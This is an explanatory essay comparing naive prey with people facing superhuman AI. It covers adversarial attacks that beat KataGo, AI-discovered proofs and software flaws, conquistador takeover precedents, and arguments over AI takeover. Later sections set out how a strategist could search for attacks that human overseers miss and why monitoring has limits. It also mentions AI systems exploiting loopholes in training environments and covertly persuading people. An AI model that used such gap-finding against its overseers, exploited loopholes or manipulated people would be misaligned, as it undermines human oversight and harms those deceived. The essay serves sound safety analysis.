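If a breach would kill 90% of unprepared animals and 50% of prepared ones, and exposing animals to predators kills 3% a year, exposure saves more animals than it kills only if the chance of a breach is above 7.5% a year. Exposure would therefore be a mistake on a remote island with one breach in 50 years, but some would be justified behind a fence that fails every ten years. The chance of a breach is hard to estimate. However, experience with cats gave the bettongs no measurable advantage when Bannister and colleagues released them, and Moseby and colleagues cite the view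 that wallabies and their relatives can't survive with introduced predators at any density.

The calculation also leaves out the main reason for exposing these animals, which is that conservationists want them to live outside havens again. About 70% of more than 45 attempts to re-establish woylies failed, probably because of predators. Havens cover a tiny part of the land these species once occupied, and John Gould, lead author on the study of the 123 other animals, says they "buy us time".

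In the meantime, spreading each species over more havens would limit the damage from any one breach. Legge and colleagues found that 29 of the 67 vulnerable kinds were in no haven and another 15 were in only one or two, while woylies were in ten. The 11 newest havens had added no new species, according to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Thirteen mammal extinctions prevented by havens, study*. Small, isolated populations also become inbred, so managers have to move animals between them. *Two-Way Gateway Designs to Allow Free Movement Between Safe Havens for Bettongs* describes a trial of gates that would let the animals move between havens on their own.

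### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What must be true of the attacker | Cost when no attack comes | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge | It can't get in, or hunts badly there | Less food and less space | Prey may be trapped with the attacker |
| Armour or a large body | It has to crush, overpower or swallow its prey | Food and time spent growing | Prey that rely on it may be too slow to flee |
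| Staying still | It waits in ambush or hunts by sight | Less food and fewer mates | Some die, but others can still run |
| Breeding all at once | Its appetite is limited and it can't multiply in time | Long waits between broods, and crowding | Each loss makes the next attack more damaging |
| Separate populations | It can't reach them all | Inbreeding, and the work of managing many sites | Populations die out one by one, or together if the cause is shared |
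| Island or fence | It can't cross, and nobody brings it across | Construction, patrols, overcrowding and lost wariness | One animal may destroy the whole population |

Separation gives the best protection while it lasts but fails the most abruptly, so it makes sense to keep several separate populations as well. A stoat that reached one of the kakapo's three breeding islands would not harm the birds on the other two, though a disease that rangers carried from island to island might.

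## Whether AI systems already use strategies people do not recognise

The best evidence on this question comes from Go, chess, mathematics and computer security, where people can usually find out whether a strategy succeeded. An AI system might succeed with a strategy that people knew about but could not evaluate, one they had overlooked but understand once they see it, or one they would not recognise as a winner even after seeing it.

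In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's top professionals. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo made a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board, though players learn from a young age to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalling that players thought AlphaGo's operator might have made a mistake. The move was legal, so anyone could have listed it, but experts had overlooked the idea and did not recognise it as good when they first saw it. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge.

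Professionals' play has since moved closer to that of the programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" is high when a single move can affect several fights. It began to rise after 2008, was highest from 2016 to 2019, and then settled slightly below the level of a strong Go program. The early start suggests that AlphaGo was not the only cause. Professionals also make more errors as fights accumulate in the later middlegame, so they seem to have learned to enter complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs do.

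### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people can learn ideas previously found only in a machine. The researchers searched for unfamiliar ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

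AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, which they wrote as a vector v. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, and the team compared the one it rated best with worse ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the best continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a worse one. The team looked for the v whose entries had the smallest total size while satisfying

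v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The best continuation has to score at least as high on the concept as the worse one at every step. The rule needs some margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise pass. Keeping the total size of the vector's entries small sets most of them to zero, which makes the concept simpler. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero tries to avoid.

Many of the resulting vectors were useless or matched ideas that people already had, so the team filtered them. For each candidate, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final one about positions involving the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's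 games did. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates remained.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words or told them which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

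| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without that pawn advance, the sacrifice would lose. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and about sacrificing queens, but this combination was new to the grandmaster. He went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

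The evidence that the grandmasters learned is fairly weak. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 that looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The experiment also had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they think such experienced players do that anyway.

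If the gains are real, a handful of examples is enough to teach people at least some concepts that a machine found first. But the team chose concepts that another program could learn, so the experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Even after the lessons, four of the best players in the world missed slightly more than half of the puzzles.

Other research gives some reason to expect that machine concepts will be hard to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

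The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988 that the best kind of learning machine would teach people what it had learned. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the strongest test is whether people can then solve problems they could not solve before. AlphaZero did not teach anyone by itself, since researchers had to extract the concepts and choose the examples. Language models can write explanations, but their explanations were not yet good enough in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a study that tried to teach people a strategy for choosing informative examples.

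### When the stronger player is naive

An AI system can also fail to recognise a strategy, even in a game it plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When the researchers blocked that strategy and repeated the training, the new attacker used a completely different one.

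In the second attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, while the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the danger in time, and the attacker captures the whole ring. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move.

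The attacking Go program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had no more experience of such an opponent than island bettongs had of cats. Its failure looks like level 1 naivety, in which prey do not recognise the danger at all. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network without limit, and KataGo did not change from game to game. The weak player therefore beat a much stronger one partly because it had an excellent model of its opponent. People facing an AI system may lack that advantage.

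### Why the repairs failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer added positions containing these rings as starting points for a small share of its training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they trained KataGo in nine rounds, each against an attacker that had adapted to the previous round. In the other, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network, in case that type caused the weakness.

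The first two repairs worked well against the attacks used in training. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

| Repaired program | New attack | Program's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Lures the program into giving away two stones that the rules then stop it from winning back | 512 | 91% |
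| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

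The systems play strongly at all these settings. Tseng and colleagues rate KataGo above human level at 64 steps, and the vision transformer as about equal to the best humans at 32,768 steps.

After the repairs, attackers needed more training to succeed, and some could no longer beat a program that searched deeply. But the program that had been through nine rounds of training still lost to attackers trained with at most 26% as much computing power. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, and an experienced player can explain the defence to a beginner. The programs saw many examples without learning the general idea, rather like the damselfish that learned to fear one predator but ignored its close relative after a change of diet.

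Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions. They think training against a much wider range of attacks could eventually work. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known flaws of self-taught Go programs.

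Repairs to software can fail in the same way. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an attacker and a defender took turns, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the repair and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing contests, so they are not independent trials.

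### Proofs that people had not found

AI systems produced mathematics in 2026 that experts had looked for and missed. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes how Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The specialists who had tried it began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT left it in its original form and found a proof they had not expected. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared this to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention".

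Mathematicians could follow the proof once they saw it, and Terence Tao pointed out that it implicitly links numbers with probability. The proof therefore used an approach that people had overlooked but could understand. The same seems true of a May 2026 result on how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than people had known how to make, and independent mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion to it.

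The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to classify. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether they can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had proved that they can. Quanta Magazine reported that the company had checked the result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The manuscript was 166 pages long, whereas in May, according to Castelvecchi, AI systems could write proofs of only three or four pages.

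Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the proof Lean checked does not correspond to the written argument. The check therefore supports the theorem, but people who study the manuscript are reading a different argument.

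Even so, this is weak evidence of a strategy that people could not recognise. A proof can be hard to follow because it relies on ideas that readers lack, as a drawing of an air conditioner would for someone in the tenth century, but it can also be hard to follow because it is long and badly written. *Even more on AI and math* predicts that AI systems will produce many proofs that people will not understand, if only because nobody has time to read them all. Such a reader is more like the chess novice, who could check each of Deep Blue's moves but could not calculate far enough ahead. Mathematicians had also spent several years exploring blow-ups of this general kind, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The evidence would be stronger if experts worked through the proof for years and still could not see why it succeeded.

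A better candidate, though an old one, comes from physics. Dharna and colleagues mention algorithms that proposed experiments in quantum optics. Expert researchers saw the plans and at first dismissed them as impossible, but later found that they worked. But most of the 26 surprises that Dharna and colleagues describe are easier to understand afterwards. Typically, an AI system found a loophole in its instructions or training environment, and the researchers could see what it was once they looked.

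### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Computer security is closer to a real conflict than Go or mathematics, because attackers and defenders use the same skills. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding a flaw as a separate skill from turning a known flaw into a working attack.

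Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build attacks, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

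The kinds of flaw matter more here than the number. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but found that it had not uncovered any entirely new class of flaw. Some of the flaws had survived for years in heavily tested software, yet programmers could understand them on seeing them. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two network security companies, reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Experts knew the parts but had overlooked the combination, as they had with AlphaZero's queen sacrifice.

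These organisations used Mythos Preview themselves and received its findings, but an attacker would not explain the flaw to the victim. The victim might not learn of it until after the damage, even if they could have understood it in an hour.

### Where nobody can check

Most of the clear cases so far are therefore options that people had overlooked, and very few are strategies that experts could not recognise even when shown. But nearly all come from fields where people can test an idea easily and safely. Yudkowsky's example of the air conditioner depends on nobody switching it on, whereas checking a proof in Lean or playing a game to the end shows whether a strategy works without doing any harm.

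Tests that take little effort to run also help AI systems find new strategies. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that an AI system can succeed even with a tiny chance of success per attempt if each attempt takes little effort and a computer can pick out the ones that work. For example, if each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 50,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success.

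A person being persuaded has no such test. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, cite an experiment by a Swiss group in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people do. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing opinions before and after. Someone who wanted to manipulate many people could do the same, and keep whatever worked without knowing why. But people who change their minds can't easily tell whether they were persuaded by a good argument or by a technique they have no name for. The Swiss researchers didn't tell the people in their experiment that AI was trying to persuade them, and Generous and colleagues note that well-funded groups could have been using AI in the same way without anyone knowing.

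The small number of unrecognisable strategies on record is also hard to interpret, because records can include only those that somebody eventually noticed. Biologists have the same problem with prey that died out before anyone studied them. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they took little comfort from this because a country that made one would try to keep it secret.

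## How far the comparison between naive prey and people holds

The research on naive prey tells people something about AI only if an argument connects the two. It would go roughly like this:

1. Defenders with no experience of a kind of attack often fail when they first meet it.
2. An AI system that was a better strategist than people would be an attacker of that kind.
3. People would not learn fast enough to recover.
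4. So people's defence should not rest on recognising the system's strategy.

The last line is the conclusion. Biologists have tested the first premise directly. The second is a claim about AI systems, which field biology can't confirm or refute. Biologists' work on learning shows what the third depends on, but not how well people would do. The argument also assumes that the system would act against people at all, a separate dispute that facts about bettongs can't settle.

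### Do inexperienced defenders usually fail?

The meta-analyses found little lasting naivety in small land mammals and more in aquatic prey. But they mostly describe populations that survived first contact, so they probably understate how often prey fail. Famous disasters such as Guam overstate it, because invasions in which the predator died out get little attention.

An invader can be naive too, which Sih and colleagues call a novelty disadvantage. They use this idea to explain three common outcomes of invasions. Very often the invader dies out, perhaps because novelty hurt it more than it hurt the residents. Sometimes it becomes a pest immediately, because both its prey and the predators that might have controlled it are naive. Sometimes it stays rare for years and then suddenly multiplies, perhaps because novelty neither helped nor harmed it much at first and it later evolved the traits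 it needed. These explanations are hypotheses, and Sih and colleagues did not measure how often each one is right.

In the slow invasions, the newcomer may adapt faster than its prey. If ten snakes arrive on an island with 10,000 birds and each snake attacks 20 birds in a month, 98% of the birds will have had no encounter with a snake by the end of that month. The snakes are under strong pressure to adapt to the birds, which are under hardly any pressure to adapt to them. But ten snakes carry little genetic variation, which may slow their evolution.

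So "often" is too strong, or at least unproven. The evidence supports the weaker premise that inexperienced defenders sometimes fail at first contact, and that some of those that fail lose everything. That is still a concern for a defender with only one population.

### When the defenders were people

Conflicts between groups of people are a closer test than naive prey, because the defenders could reason and talk. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo collected three from the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts.

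| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Dates | 1519–1521 | From 1532 | 1506–1513 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the end | Some Inca generals | Factions in local conflicts |
| Disease | Smallpox during the war | Plague before and during the conquest | Not a factor |
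| Did the defenders have guns? | No | No | Yes, sometimes more than he did |

Pizarro got a meeting with the Inca emperor by promising peace, gifts and useful information. At the meeting, his men opened fire on the emperor's attendants and took the emperor hostage. Pizarro then gave orders to the Incas through him. Cortés had done much the same to the Aztec emperor, inside the emperor's own palace.

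Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. He thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had been seizing ports around Africa for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with modest advantages can occasionally take over a large part of the world, so an AI system might not need overwhelming advantages. He adds that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

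The Aztecs were wary of Cortés, so they had recognised some danger. Kokotajlo's *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* lists guesses he made before reading the histories. He gave a 65% probability to a prediction that included Aztec leaders not considering that Cortés might kidnap the emperor. If that is right, they overlooked an option they would have understood at once if someone had mentioned it, like the man who forgot that city regulations might forbid his driveway.

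Yudkowsky, who defined cognitive uncontainability, draws a different lesson from the same conquest. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their best guess that it would use "weird technology that we didn’t even think was possible". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the Aztecs facing guns.

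But Kokotajlo predicted that guns had mattered mainly as a surprise, and guessed (with only 20% confidence in the exact order) that steel armour, horses and steel weapons had all mattered more. *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* remarks more bluntly that the conquistadors "didn't do anything magical". On this account, the fall of Mexico is a poor example of defeat by incomprehensible technology, because the losers faced an experienced opponent whose methods they could mostly have understood.

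Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease mostly explains the European conquests. One pointed out that smallpox had killed the previous Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. The same reader noted that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. A lack of immunity is also a kind of naivety, but it isn't evidence about whether people can recognise a strategy. In Africa the Europeans were the ones facing a new disease, malaria, and they were vulnerable to it until quinine protected them.

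Kokotajlo first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew that concession after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed. His best answer to the objection about disease is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague. But Afonso is also the weakest evidence about naivety, because his opponents had cannons and knew about sieges, and he wanted ports rather than whole empires.

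He also rejects the charge of cherry-picking, because all three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades and, he says, the conquistadors had few failures. Those failures included the expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier led the force that Spain's governor in Cuba sent to arrest Cortés. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Afonso also failed to take Aden in 1513.

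### Would an AI system be a novel attacker?

Unlike prey animals, people build the predator they may have to defend against, in this case an AI system. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress, add clever tests and make changes. AI companies can do all of this, and they also have to obey laws and sell products that people find useful. Their models learn from human writing, so many of the models' plans may resemble plans that people have already written down.

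*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects to any comparison of AI with a separate species. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes this description in order to disagree with it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers grow these systems rather than design them. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour. They also deny that learning from human writing makes a system think like a human. Zvi Mowshowitz explains why in his *Book Review*. A person can predict what somebody similar will say by imagining being them, but a system very unlike people probably has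 to predict what they will say some other way.

Garry Kasparov studied Deep Blue and learned something true about it, but this helped him only until the machine improved. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how a pawn sacrifice stunned Kasparov in the first game of his 1996 match against the computer, because he believed no computer would make such a move. He lost that game but won the match. He thought his biggest advantage might have been that he could work out the machine's priorities and avoid giving it a concrete goal, while it "couldn’t do the same to me". Deep Blue won their rematch a year later.

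An AI system trained on human writing may be able to do to people what Deep Blue could not do to Kasparov. A system that has read millions of accounts of human plans, quarrels and mistakes would resemble the invaders that Sih and colleagues expect to do best, those that have experience with similar prey but are unfamiliar to the residents. Training on human writing may make such a system less strange to people, but it also removes much of the disadvantage that many invaders have from being unfamiliar with the residents.

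The comparison with prey leaves out something worse. The cats of Kerguelen did not choose a way of hunting because albatross chicks would fail to recognise it. A strategist can look for the gaps in a defence. Suppose people would recognise a share q of all possible attacks. An attacker that picks one at random goes unrecognised with probability 1 − q. An attacker that can examine n independent attacks and predict which ones people would recognise finds at least one gap with probability

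1 − qⁿ.

If people recognise 95% of possible attacks, a random attack gets past them one time in 20, but an attacker that examines 60 attacks has about a 95% chance of finding one they would miss. If people improve to 99%, the attacker needs to examine about 300 for the same chance. The program that beat KataGo could check attacks against its opponent in this way. An AI system facing people would have a much rougher model of them, so it would sometimes be wrong about what they would notice.

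People could also lose to a strategy they recognised. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers AI systems that work together against people and have roughly human abilities in research and planning, rather than the vastly superior intelligence the usual argument assumes. If such systems won, people would be at level 3 of naivety, like the water voles that flee from mink into burrows the mink can enter.

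Rulers have sometimes been defeated by soldiers they knew well. In January 2026, the economist James Miller published a catalogue of historical precedents for thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong. One group concerns rulers whose own soldiers turned on them. The Ottoman sultans, for example, created the Janissaries by taking boys from Christian families, raising them in barracks and making them the sultan's personal slaves, so that they would have no other loyalty. The Janissaries later killed one sultan and blocked another's military reforms. This weakens the hope that people will be safe from systems they trained themselves, but it is hardly evidence of naivety, because the court had trained the Janissaries from childhood and knew exactly what they were.

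Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument doesn't require naivety either. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that people can predict that a superintelligence would get its way, just as a chess novice expects Deep Blue to win without being able to predict its moves.

Kraus doubts this, because intelligence is not the same as power. A chess program starts with a full set of pieces, but an AI system might have to steal a copy of itself, get into a laboratory and invent new weapons while billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI systems tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those other systems might side with it. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would decide to.

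The second premise is therefore plausible but unproven. AI systems have so far mostly produced strategies that people had overlooked but could understand, and those systems were generally not trying to hide anything from the people studying them.

### Would people learn in time?

People have a large advantage over bettongs because they can prepare for an attack that has never happened, and one person who notices a new kind of fraud can warn millions of others the same day. Kraus expects job losses, deepfake scams, autonomous weapons and other disruptions before anyone builds a superhuman system, and he thinks public alarm could lead governments to act. He quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that "[h]umanity isn’t great at responding to shocks" and objects, fairly, that assessing such a sweeping claim would take a whole book.

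Their more important argument is that people can learn by testing an AI system and correcting their mistakes only while it is too weak to kill everyone. After that point, they say, people's methods have to work the first time. Albatross chicks attacked by cats are in a similar position, since they rarely get a second try. Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the AI problem with landing a spacecraft, though engineers who fail at that can try again for a few hundred million dollars.

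Kraus asks why there should be such a clean break. If each generation of AI systems is only slightly more capable than the last, people can learn from one generation's failures and use its systems to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that progress will be gradual and still say that one of those small steps will be the first to make a takeover possible. But then the safety methods would have to survive only a small change in conditions, which is less likely to break them.

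The history of large animals gives some support to both sides. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post by kpurens on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many large mammals died out soon after people reached new continents, but that far fewer did in Africa, where they had evolved alongside people. The post draws the hopeful conclusion that people could adapt alongside AI. But African animals had a great many generations to adjust while human hunters slowly improved. AI systems can improve greatly within a single human generation, so people would have to adapt by learning and changing their institutions.

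People may also see less of what is happening as AI research is automated. In *Import AI 443*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a report which predicts that people would probably oversee the research less as AI systems did more of it. It also predicts that faster progress would make it harder for researchers, executives and governments to notice problems, understand them and intervene. If this is right, people would have less information and less time to use it.

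The conquest of Peru shows that people can learn quickly and still lose. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He had clearly learned how to beat the Spaniards in the field. But by then they held the capital. He couldn't retake it, and his followers gradually gave up.

Warnings can also fail to arrive. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor thirteen years after Cortés seized the Aztec one, and the Inca court seems not to have heard of the earlier capture. Today such news would spread worldwide in minutes. But AI systems can also share lessons, since every copy can receive an improvement made to one. Fast communication, which gives people a large advantage over prey, therefore probably gives them none over an AI system.

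The third premise is the hardest to judge. It is true almost by definition if the first serious attack is decisive, and probably false if people survive several attacks and can see what caused them.

### What a comparison can prove

Critics also object to arguing by analogy. Kraus warns that analogies can suggest mistaken parallels, especially for a technology without a clear precedent. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares answer comparisons that make superintelligence look easier to control by listing ways it would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which is just another analogy. Someone could answer that nuclear weapons developed from explosives, while today's AI developed from fairly harmless chat assistants. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is full of examples that "don't quite make sense". A commenter in a discussion of *That Alien Message*,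 a story by Yudkowsky, goes further and says that reasoning by analogy "isn't real reasoning". In the commenter's view, people should use stories to test a model of how things work, and then rely on the model.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. Although it would support their conclusion, they reject the claim that AI systems will take revenge for years of unpaid work, because it assumes that the systems would have human emotions.

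How good an analogy needs to be depends on the claim it has to support. Kokotajlo was responding to what he considered a simplistic model of how military takeovers work, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Miller wanted to show that fears about superintelligence extend familiar patterns and are not just fantasies, and his catalogue of disasters, which includes the brown tree snakes of Guam, does that. But it can't show how likely such disasters are, because it lists only cases where something went wrong. If there had been a hundred disasters, the rate would be 50% among 200 similar situations but only 0.5% among 20,000.

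Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to estimate rates by putting superhuman AI into several reference classes, or groups of comparable events. These are the weighted averages for extinction within 50 years:

| Reference class | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
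| Species faced with a newly arrived, far more capable species | 6.7% |

The highest estimate is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The last class, which includes island birds killed by introduced mammals, is the most relevant to the comparison with naive prey. Its estimate is very uncertain, because the individual figures range from zero to 67% and averaging them differently gives about 0.5%. The class also doesn't measure naivety, since an animal that recognised people as a threat could still die out if they ploughed up its habitat.

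Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which one a person's estimate depends on. Here, the more weight people give to what humans have done to other species, the more worried they should be.

The comparison with prey is most useful as a source of mechanisms that people can check elsewhere. For example, a defender that responds only above a threshold will miss any attack whose cues fall below it, whether the defender is a damselfish or a bank's fraud detector. This follows from how the defence works, so the two defenders need not be alike in other ways. KataGo's defeat shows that a capable defender outside biology can also fail against an attack unlike anything in its experience. Nobody can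 use prey to estimate the probability that an AI system would find such an attack on people.

### When recognition is still worth having

Even if all three premises are true, people should keep trying to recognise attacks, because a barrier is a burden every day, while responding to a recognised attack is a burden only when one comes. Kraus suggests, for instance, that fast, cheap language models could read other AI systems' memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. This might catch many careless or less capable systems, even if it missed the best strategist.

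Suppose the chance of an attack is 2% a year. An attack that people recognise causes a loss of 5, one that they miss causes a loss of 100, and a barrier that stops every attack costs 1 a year. If people recognise a share q of attacks, relying on recognition has an expected yearly loss of

0.02 × [5q + 100(1 − q)].

With q at 95% this is about 0.2, so the barrier would be a waste of money. Recognition is the better choice whenever q is above about 53%. But if a missed attack causes a loss of 10,000, people need the barrier unless they recognise more than 99.5% of attacks, which would be very hard against a strategist that searches for gaps.

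## Defences against superior AI that do not depend on recognising its strategy

The barrier in that calculation stopped every attack, which no real defence does. A burrow protects a vole only from animals too wide to enter it, and every defence against an AI system likewise depends on some fact about that system or its surroundings. Monitoring is of limited use here because a monitor has to tell harmful from harmless activity.

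### Limits on capability

One defence is to limit AI capability so that nobody builds a superior system. This does not require a theory of what such a system would do, but it does require a way to measure capability, a limit low enough to be safe, and compliance from everyone who could build one.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. OpenAI also wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold. Its reasoning is close to Yudkowsky's idea of uncontainability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the argument that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our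 understanding may also be beyond our control".

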